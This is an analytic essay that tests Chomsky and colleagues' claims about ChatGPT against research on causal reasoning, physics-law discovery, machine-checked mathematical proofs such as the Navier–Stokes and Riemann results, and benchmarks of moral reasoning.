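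Newer models can also do worse than older ones. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of invalid counterfactual claims, while the older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" (it depends) 92% of the time. The same failure to commit is among the essay's criticisms of ChatGPT, though there it concerned discussions of ethics.

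Researchers can make memorised answers useless by changing the problem. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes RE-IMAGINE, which rewrites existing problems at each of Pearl's levels. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) instead puts a language model in a simulated world where forces follow unfamiliar rules. The model places test particles, observes their slightly blurred paths, proposes a law and revises it. The researchers then check how well the law predicts the paths of new particles.

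*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) starts with a room containing three movable balls and a grey tile, then changes one physical law in each of 14 further scenes. A model that recites Newton's laws in these scenes will be wrong. In both tests, the model has to propose a physical law and try it out, which the essay said was missing from machine learning. These tests measure how well a model does this better than any question about apples could.

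### Predicting planets without Newton

According to the essay, some enthusiasts are proud of programs that predict "the motion of physical bodies" without using Newton's laws, but such predictions are pseudoscience even when they succeed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly such a program.

They simulated planets orbiting suns and wrote down their positions as long sequences of tokens, one sequence for each of 10 million solar systems. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to predict the next position. It did so almost perfectly on solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions follow the true values, and 1 is perfect.)

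Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from his discovery that they are ellipses, but he could not say why. Newton's law of gravitation supplied the reason:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

The force F between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them. G is a constant. To find out whether their network had made the same step, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces, then had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Searches on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

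This supports the essay's point that excellent prediction is not evidence of a grasp of causes. But in *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the failure came from how the network was set up. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together in space. It never learned a good map of the space, so it could not work out distances.

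Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain numbers instead and added some noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only with about 0.9. With just two positions, they could read the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over short time steps, the last two determine the next one.

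The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, so training that rewards only prediction does not push a network toward Newton's laws. Liu and colleagues had to steer theirs toward computing forces, and they knew which quantity to look for. Their network used the force without writing down a law, but the paper cites work from 2019 and 2020 in which machine learning recovered equations from data with the help of strong built-in assumptions. The essay's sentence about physical laws was therefore too broad when it appeared.

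We can't conclude much about a general reasoning model from either experiment. The orbit networks were trained only on coordinates, while a chatbot's training text includes Newton's law many times, and a user can ask the chatbot to apply it. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three chatbots: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with an unlabelled number for ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 numbers. The numbers were the strengths of the gravitational force, but the prompt didn't include that information. Most of the answers across five solar systems were poor.

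The pattern was visible in the sample prompt, which gives the value 0.00002908 at position (−26.06, −7.01) and 0.00002909 at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each value by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212 both times, as Newton's law requires. The models, which date from 2025, were supposed to be good at physics, so failing to notice this is a real weakness. But it is not a failure to explain orbits, because nobody had asked them to do that.

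### Flat earth and round earth

Chomsky and colleagues criticized machine-learning systems because they can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. They wrote that humans, by contrast, are limited in what they can rationally conjecture. Aaronson replied that a system will learn false facts from false data, and asked, "how could it be otherwise?"

He has a point, because a learner that no evidence could convince of a flat earth would have to know the shape of the earth in advance. It would also fail in the simulated worlds above, where the right answer contradicts ordinary physics. The essay says that to be right "it must be possible to be wrong", and it calls Aristotle's mistaken theory of falling apples a possible one. Some people today believe the earth is flat, so people can learn it. Markus Blumenstock, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, added that brainwashed people cannot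 tell they have been brainwashed.

The word "rationally" suggests a better version of the claim. Someone who hears that the earth is flat can check this against other things they know, such as time zones and ships that sink below the horizon. Training on text includes no such check. It makes a model more likely to produce whatever the text says, true or false, so the model can learn a falsehood that people repeat often enough. Human feedback corrects this only when the raters can spot the mistake. This is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence.

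The essay confuses what a network could have learned from other data with what it holds after training. A child raised among flat-earthers could also learn that the earth is flat. This does not mean that a trained model is equally ready to accept either shape. The premise drift that Wang and colleagues found suggests it is not, because models that revert to real-world facts are having trouble setting aside what they have learned. A fair comparison would give people and models the same false claim with the same support, then check whether either identified the conflict with time zones.

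### Stated reasons and real ones

A model that gives the right answer and a correct explanation might still have reached the answer in some other way, then added the explanation because such explanations usually follow such answers in text. This is the hardest objection for the models' defenders to answer, because more correct explanations cannot refute it. Marcus made the general point in 2023: "you can't infer underlying psychology and internal representations directly from behavior".

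Behaviour can still provide evidence if researchers intervene by changing a model's input and observing how its answers change. Removing the stated causes from CLadder questions hardly altered the models' accuracy. If a model explained one of those answers by citing the causes, its explanation would probably leave out what had actually determined the answer. Clarke and colleagues also deleted single tokens from questions for GPT-5.2, apparently without its reasoning mode, and ran each version 100 times. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" cut accuracy from 100% to about zero, though no sensible account of the causes in that question would mention the word.

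With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's score on deterministic counterfactuals falls from 94.0% to 70.1%. The reasoning it writes before answering therefore helps it answer correctly. But reasoning also gives the model more computation, so the gain does not prove that the answer depended on each written step.

A system can also apply a rule without being able to state it. The network that Liu and colleagues trained on two positions computed the force of gravity but had no way to say so. Similarly, Chomsky himself holds that children follow rules of grammar they cannot state. And most adults who say that gravity makes apples fall are repeating what they learned at school. We usually find out whether they understand it by giving them an unfamiliar case, and we can test machines the same way.

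### Scoring the claim about explanation

The claim was mostly right about early ChatGPT. A model trained on textbooks could recite an explanation of gravity, but GPT-3.5-turbo was barely better than guessing on CLadder, even with the giveaways, and no better on CounterBench.

Chomsky's claim is false as worded if it describes a limit on machine learning, because programs had recovered physical laws from data before his essay. A narrower claim, that language models cannot reason soundly about causes they have not read about, is in doubt but not refuted. GPT-5.5's score on deterministic counterfactuals is the best evidence against this narrower claim, while its score on CounterBench is the best evidence for it. Whether models can discover new explanations is a separate question.

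The human-likeness reading has the most support. People do not reverse their answer to a probability problem because half of "hard-working" is missing, and the orbit predictor of Vafa and colleagues used a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. But that predictor was a small network trained only on positions, and the model affected by the missing half-word was probably answering without reasoning. Testing reasoning models and people with the same deletions would better show how far the difference still holds.

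## Making and correcting conjectures in mathematics and science

Following Popper, Chomsky and his co-authors held that intelligence requires both "creative conjectures" and "creative criticism". A program might explain events well without meeting this standard, just by repeating explanations that people have already found.

Popper's preference for improbable theories follows from a rule of probability. For any two statements A and B,

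P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

so a theory can only become less probable as it claims more. "This apple will fall" is a safe bet. "Any two masses attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance" covers apples, tides and planets, and a single planet in the wrong place would count against it. Popper valued the second kind of statement because it says more and because astronomers can go and look for the planet.

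The essay's argument from Popper to ChatGPT uses "probable" in two senses. Popper meant the probability that a theory is true. A language model computes the probability that a token comes next in a text, which can be quite different. After the words "Einstein explained gravity as", the most probable continuation states the very theory that the essay calls "highly improbable". Long texts are also improbable as wholes, even if every word is an obvious choice. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token argument a probability of 0.9, the probability of the complete argument is

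0.9^1000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^−46

Predicting tokens therefore does not prevent a model from producing a bold theory, but the model also needs a way to tell which bold theories are good.

### How a reasoning model discards a bad attempt

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A model might first guess that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the guess is −1. A reasoning model writes this down as it works, and because it predicts each new token from all the text before it, it becomes more likely to make a different guess. It might then try (x − 1)²(x + 1), which does multiply out to the original expression. A square is never negative, and x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, so their product is never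 negative either.

Training strengthens this habit. Typically, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks the answers. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The two successful attempts scored 0.75 above that average, so the training algorithm makes their steps more probable and the steps in the other six slightly less probable. Over many problems, useful moves such as testing a small case or backtracking from a contradiction become more common. A good approach can be improbable at first, but the model must try it occasionally for training to reinforce it.

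Reliable checking also makes long shots worthwhile. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Without a check, the few good attempts would be hard to find among almost 300 bad ones. A model may miss a mistake again when it checks its own work, so developers sometimes add a different kind of checker.

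### What a proof checker adds

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. The user states a theorem in code and supplies a proof, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message, and a model can revise the step and try again. Fluent wording can win over a human rater, but it doesn't affect whether a proof passes Lean's check.

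Until recently, writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious", according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). They can still be very long, because Lean's library lacks many results that a paper can cite. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of an OpenAI model that resolved a conjecture about distances between points. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

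Lean does not check whether the code states the intended problem or whether the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the wrong factorisation above as if it were a finished proof and asked for a Lean version. The model corrected the factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof, but a reader who knew only that the Lean file had passed might have trusted the faulty written proof.

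### Three benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems, some of which would take experts weeks to solve. Each has a definite answer, so the test does not ask for proofs. When Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), which GPT-5.2 Pro raised to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro to 38%. QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

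The last score comes from a corrected set of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes explain only part of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of 48 problems. Even if errors had made it fail all 19 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed, it would have solved 18 of the other 29, or 62%.

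OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of those 48 problems. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the 20 problems Epoch had kept back and 25% on the other 28. These figures show no sign that access inflated the score.

FrontierMath's problems have known answers, so Epoch built a harder test from problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those on a website that Thomas Bloom runs were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 that Bloom picked for their interest and difficulty. Each model got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no internet access, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

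GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra proved one conjecture in 16 hours for $247 and disproved another in 15 hours for $218 by finding a counterexample. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra solved the first two problems every time it tried them, but it never solved the other 63, most of which it attempted two to five times. Some of these failures may come from having to write everything in Lean.

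The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests conjecture outside mathematics. Players enter unfamiliar game-like environments and have to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also by the foundation, reports scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

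The 62.7% figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the environment. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower score is fairer for comparing models. The gap suggests that Astra's remaining failures had much to do with keeping track of what it had already tried.

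### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The Week's *Proof* recalls that the mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that they were "totally inaccessible to computers". One of the problems is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had found a case where they do.

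According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), some groups of agents tried to prove that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly, while others looked for a case where it doesn't. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents found a vortex that stretches and spins faster without limit while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version of the result.

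People chose the problem and steered the search, but the problem did not include the vortex. According to OpenAI, the agents had to think of it, abandon versions that failed and show that the enormous terms in the equations cancel. This is conjecture and correction in the ordinary sense. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI model had found, if it holds up.

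Mathematicians have disputed the importance of the result and the origin of its central idea. The prize rules allow an outside force, but many mathematicians care more about fluids without one, and *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) describes the allowance as a loophole. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already seen that the force might be used to break the equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been pursuing this idea. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI's models benefited from this unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

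By October, experts reading the proof increasingly thought it did not follow the Spanish mathematicians' route, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese summary of Scientific American's reporting. If the experts are right, the agents' idea was more original than it first seemed, and OpenAI published the proof without fully understanding it.

The written proof and the Lean proof also differ. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code needs five. Bastounis and colleagues found another estimate that the code proves by a different argument. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers who found it, still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics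 does not add up* (2026). There is therefore better evidence for the theorem than for the written proof, which mathematicians still have to check by reading.

### More proofs than anyone can read

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems, of which OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% completely and 27% in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed some result on roughly one in eleven.

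Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. It had published its prompts for only ten, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had with the rest. The collection is good evidence that the model can solve many open problems, but weak evidence that any particular result without a Lean proof is correct. One such result, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unchecked in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said it made his work easier but he did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article.

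Outside checking has since produced clearer results. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to examine the proof accepted it on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code addressed the right question. They said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

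Ten days later, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it the next day, after running several independent checkers. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the more general one that Alpöge also says he has proved, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

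By Alpöge's account, he made the opening conjecture and Claude did much of the work that followed. He says he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement, which relied on a technique that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he has yet to master some of them.

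### Research without an answer key

Few sciences have anything like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If so, Claude may have contributed, but the discovery is poor evidence that Claude can come up with a scientific conjecture. Only a full record of the exchanges could show who first proposed each idea.

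Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this kind of work more directly. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

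Two cases are a small sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the failures are consistent with the successes, since the models did best where a program could flag a wrong step and worse where they had to judge for themselves whether an experiment answered the question.

### Set problems and deep theories

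One defence of the essay is that proposing a deep theory differs from solving a problem someone else has posed. The essay's model of thought is Einstein, who was not working through a list of problems set by others. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, makes a similar distinction in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. He says the Yang–Mills proof had a fixed target, a known strategy and a computer to check each line, while a theory of quantum gravity would first require someone to choose the right physical principles. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the proof built on techniques from the 1980s, and that ten people like the inventor of those techniques would have completed it by the 1990s.

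This defence is right that no AI system has proposed a physical theory as important as general relativity. But very few scientists have either, and the essay made a broader claim, that such programs lack the conjecture and criticism involved in all human thought. A mathematician working on a set problem constantly does both, guessing at intermediate results and constructions and rejecting most of them. The models have also criticised human conjectures. Astra refuted two of Erdős's, counting the further attempts, and 78 of OpenAI's October results are counterexamples.

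A related complaint, which The Week attributes to a writer in Wired, is that the machines succeed by brute force. The Navier–Stokes search cost millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, but it was far too small to try everything. The agents produced about 10^11 tokens, while a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 possible strings of 20 words. Their success therefore depended mostly on choosing what to try. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that using many agents together accounted for less than 10% of the success, IT之家 reports.

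The essay has a better case on understanding, because the models have so far been much better at finding out what is true than at explaining why. It praised Einstein's theory because "it actually tells you why" apples fall, and a proof of 17 million lines does not explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said that mathematics was never just about proving results but about building structures and understanding them, 72news.ru reports. She also called the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. Alpöge plans to write the argument out properly, which may make it easier to understand.

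### Are these still "programs like ChatGPT"?

The other defence is that the successes came from systems trained by reward and equipped with tools, which the essay did not discuss. But training by reward does not distinguish them from the ChatGPT of 2023, because OpenAI had already trained that model on human ratings. Rewarding correct answers instead of highly rated ones is still machine learning, which Chomsky and his co-authors said they feared would "degrade our science".

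The models' use of tools is a better argument. People wrote Lean's rules by hand, so if a model needed Lean's error messages to find a proof, as it may have for the Erdős problems, the credit belongs to machine learning combined with those rules. According to OpenAI, the Navier–Stokes agents reached their solution before the Lean work began. We can't be sure their written proof was sound at that point, because the later Lean version took a different route in places. FrontierMath is a cleaner test because, although models can run short Python calculations, no program checks whether their arguments are valid before they submit an answer.

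If needing outside criticism disqualified a thinker, it would disqualify most scientists, who rely on instruments, referees and rivals to find their errors. Popper thought that science owed its objectivity to scientists criticising one another rather than to the detachment of any one of them.

The defence leaves open a narrower claim, that a network trained only to predict text could not do this. None of the results above refutes that claim, since all the models involved had further training. But if this is what the essay's "cannot" means, it does not apply to ChatGPT, which also had further training before OpenAI released it.

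### Conjecture and criticism on the three readings

Chomsky's claim was right about the ChatGPT of early 2023, but the argument from probability was a poor reason for it. That model usually answered without working through the problem, so it had little chance to catch a wrong step. Even in July 2025, the best model solved only about one in twenty of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems.

The claim is false as a statement about the limits of machine learning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest counterexample, because independent bodies certified it and the mathematician who directed the work credits the model with the crucial steps. Nothing so far refutes the narrower claim that no such system will ever propose a theory as deep as Einstein's, but the essay's only argument for it is the general one, which has failed.

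Chomsky's claim is harder to judge if it is read as being about human-likeness. People also propose ideas, test them and back out of mistakes, but not on the scale of the Navier–Stokes agents, which wrote about 130 billion tokens, or nearly 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read them all.

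## Reasoning about right and wrong

The essay's criticism of ChatGPT's ethical reasoning is based on the one conversation it prints. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, or transform it so that people could live there. ChatGPT called the question complex and controversial. It said that some people would welcome a new home for humans and other life, that others thought it wrong to alter a planet's natural state, and that the answer depended on how much one valued that state. When Watumull asked for its own view, it replied, "As an AI, I do not have personal perspective," and listed more arguments on each side. When he asked why not, it said that it had no experiences, feelings or consciousness.

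Watumull then asked whether people should seek moral help from an amoral AI, and ChatGPT again summarized both sides. Finally, he asked whether ChatGPT's moral indifference was immoral. ChatGPT answered that, without moral beliefs, it could be neither moral nor immoral, and that the people who design, train and use AI are responsible for aligning it with their principles.

Chomsky and his colleagues saw in these answers "the moral indifference born of unintelligence". In their view, ChatGPT summarised the standard arguments, refused to take a stand and shifted responsibility to its makers. They called this "something like the banality of evil", alluding to Hannah Arendt's phrase about Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who pleaded that he had followed orders.

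Among the reasons for leaving other planets alone, ChatGPT listed the "diversity and integrity of the universe's ecosystems", but nobody has found an ecosystem on Mars. ChatGPT seems to have applied a familiar argument about nature on Earth where it doesn't fit. This detail supports Chomsky's claims better than ChatGPT's neutrality does.

The conversation was meant to illustrate one side of a dilemma. According to Chomsky and colleagues, programs like ChatGPT either "overgenerate", endorsing good and bad decisions alike, or "undergenerate", committing to nothing. Their example of the first failure was Microsoft's Tay, which repeated the abuse that trolls had fed it. Their example of the second was ChatGPT, which had to produce something new to be useful and avoid offence to be acceptable. They thought OpenAI had given up novelty to avoid offence. A program that reasoned from principles could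 achieve both, because it could work out for itself which new ideas to reject. But two chatbots that failed in opposite ways are not evidence that no such program can avoid both failures.

### Inability or instruction?

Aaronson replied that ChatGPT's neutrality was "a choice, imposed by OpenAI using reinforcement learning", because ChatGPT was a consumer product. He thought the people who condemned it for not taking controversial stands would have condemned it more loudly if it had.

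OpenAI's restriction on ChatGPT is a good explanation of the disclaimers, but it does not show whether ChatGPT could reason from principles. "The False Promise of ChatGPT" acknowledges the restriction, but says OpenAI needed it because ChatGPT could not reason this way. The disagreement is about what ChatGPT would have done without the restriction, and ChatGPT's statements about itself cannot resolve it. If training rewarded the sentence "I do not have personal perspective", ChatGPT would produce that sentence whatever it was able to do.

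Only OpenAI could have run the cleanest test, which would compare the same model before and after its neutrality training. Outsiders could instead look for moral questions that the training did not cover. If ChatGPT could reason about morality and was only trained not to, its answers to those questions should give relevant reasons and reach the same verdict however the question was worded. If it lacked the ability, its reasons should be poor or its verdicts should change with the wording.

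Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, had already run something close to this second test. On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. The essay was therefore wrong to say that ChatGPT "refuses to take a stand on anything", but the contradictory advice fits the charge of overgenerating. The researchers kept three answers on each side, so their sample doesn't show how often ChatGPT gave each answer.

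In one study, 1,851 Americans read moral advice from ChatGPT before judging a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a stranger into its path. The analysis covered the 767 who correctly identified both the advice and its source. The advice influenced their judgments about as much when they knew it came from a chatbot as when they thought it came from a human adviser. In the version with the stranger, the advice reversed the majority view. Even so, 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

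Krügel and colleagues concluded that chatbots should decline to answer questions that require a moral stance, and should ideally give arguments on both sides with a caveat. ChatGPT did almost exactly that in its answer about Mars. On this view, the apathy the essay criticized is a sensible precaution, so it is poor evidence of low intelligence.

Later chatbots have used similar disclaimers. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet occasionally refused to judge a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences. They chose an option after the researchers sent a standard request to pick one. A refusal of this kind therefore does not mean that the model cannot choose, although choosing an option requires much less ability than reasoning about it.

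### Four abilities

The essay's idea of moral thinking combines several abilities that do not always occur together. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, separates recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them. Someone can know the right thing to do and not do it, or do it without being able to say why. The essay's idea also includes judging consistently and caring about the outcome, and the essay denies that ChatGPT has any of these four abilities.

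| Ability | The essay's charge | How researchers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving moral reasons | No "capacity to reason from moral principles" | Grade the model's explanations |
| Judging consistently | Endorses "ethical and unethical decisions alike" | Reword a dilemma and compare the verdicts |
| Acting on the judgment | Unable to "balance creativity with constraint" | Observe what the model does or refuses to do |
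| Caring | "Indifference to consequences" | No accepted test |

Most research has measured the first two.

### Blind comparisons with people

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 68 philosophy students to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act, and GPT-4 answered the same questions. The researchers then showed 286 American adults the student's and GPT-4's answers in pairs, without telling them that a computer had written one of each pair.

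On each quality, a participant's score could range from −10, if GPT-4 won all ten pairs, to +10, if the students did. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality, and −1 for both virtue and trustworthiness. Participants slightly preferred GPT-4's answers on these qualities, but they found neither side more compassionate. After learning that a computer had written one answer in each pair, the median participant identified the computer's answer seven times out of ten. About 70% said that the answers had differed in word choice and length.

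*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the preference to style. The choice of cases is another weakness, because recognizing that armed robbery is wrong takes little reasoning.

Two other comparisons used harder questions, from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared the usefulness of advice from Appiah and from GPT-4, as rated by business students, a panel of experts and people recruited online. It found no significant difference, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The magazine also describes a preprint by Danica Dillion and colleagues, in which 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful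 and correct" than Appiah's.

Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people who read quickly may reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. This is a strong objection to calling the models better than Appiah, though it is weaker against the Wharton study by Terwiesch and Meincke, where the raters included ethics experts. But GPT-4 had also been trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns and, in Terwiesch's words, "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah", and a good imitation would be enough for a high rating.

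Models from the time of the essay could already write plausible moral justifications. *A moral Turing test* found that people often failed to tell GPT-3.5's justifications from human ones. They agreed more with the justifications they believed were human, whether or not a human had written them.

### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) grades moral reasoning with a detailed marking scheme rather than general impressions. Its 1,000 scenarios range from whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria. Each scenario has at least 20, weighted by importance and reviewed by a second expert. A language model then checked which criteria each tested model met in the reasoning it wrote before answering. The table shows the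 share of criteria met on four of the five dimensions.

| | Identifying what matters | Weighing it logically | Helping the user decide | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 51.5% | 67.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 43.3% | 32.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 26.9% | 29.4% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 69.0% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 84.2% |

The models were better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations. Claude Opus 4.1 often recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps, which resembles ChatGPT's response to Watumull. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer left out the risk that students who relied on the tutors would think less independently and so do worse in tournaments.

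The ranking of the models is less reliable. Developers of closed models such as GPT-5 tend to show only a summary of the model's reasoning, which leaves out points that might have earned marks, while Qwen's reasoning is available in full. Longer reasoning also has more chances to meet a criterion. These differences may explain why a small Qwen model beat GPT-5.

*MoReBench* also found almost no correlation between the models' moral scores and their scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge, so the proofs of 2026 are not evidence that the same models reason well about ethics. But the comparison covered only 14 models, too few to detect a weak correlation.

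A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score. To check the criteria, experts wrote deliberately good answers of about 500 words to 30 of the scenarios. These averaged 0.53 out of a maximum of 1, and a second set arguing for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55, so a thoughtful person would evidently also miss many of the criteria.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Lazar's group had models write the criteria, as experts had done for MoReBench. The models reached up to 89% on MoReBench's own scoring. Their criteria were also less ambiguous than the experts', and when the group removed ambiguities from the experts' criteria, the models' original scores rose. Lazar concludes that reasoning about single written cases is "either solved or solvable". This is too optimistic, because listing what matters in a dilemma is easier than weighing it, and the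 models scored lowest on weighing, on average.

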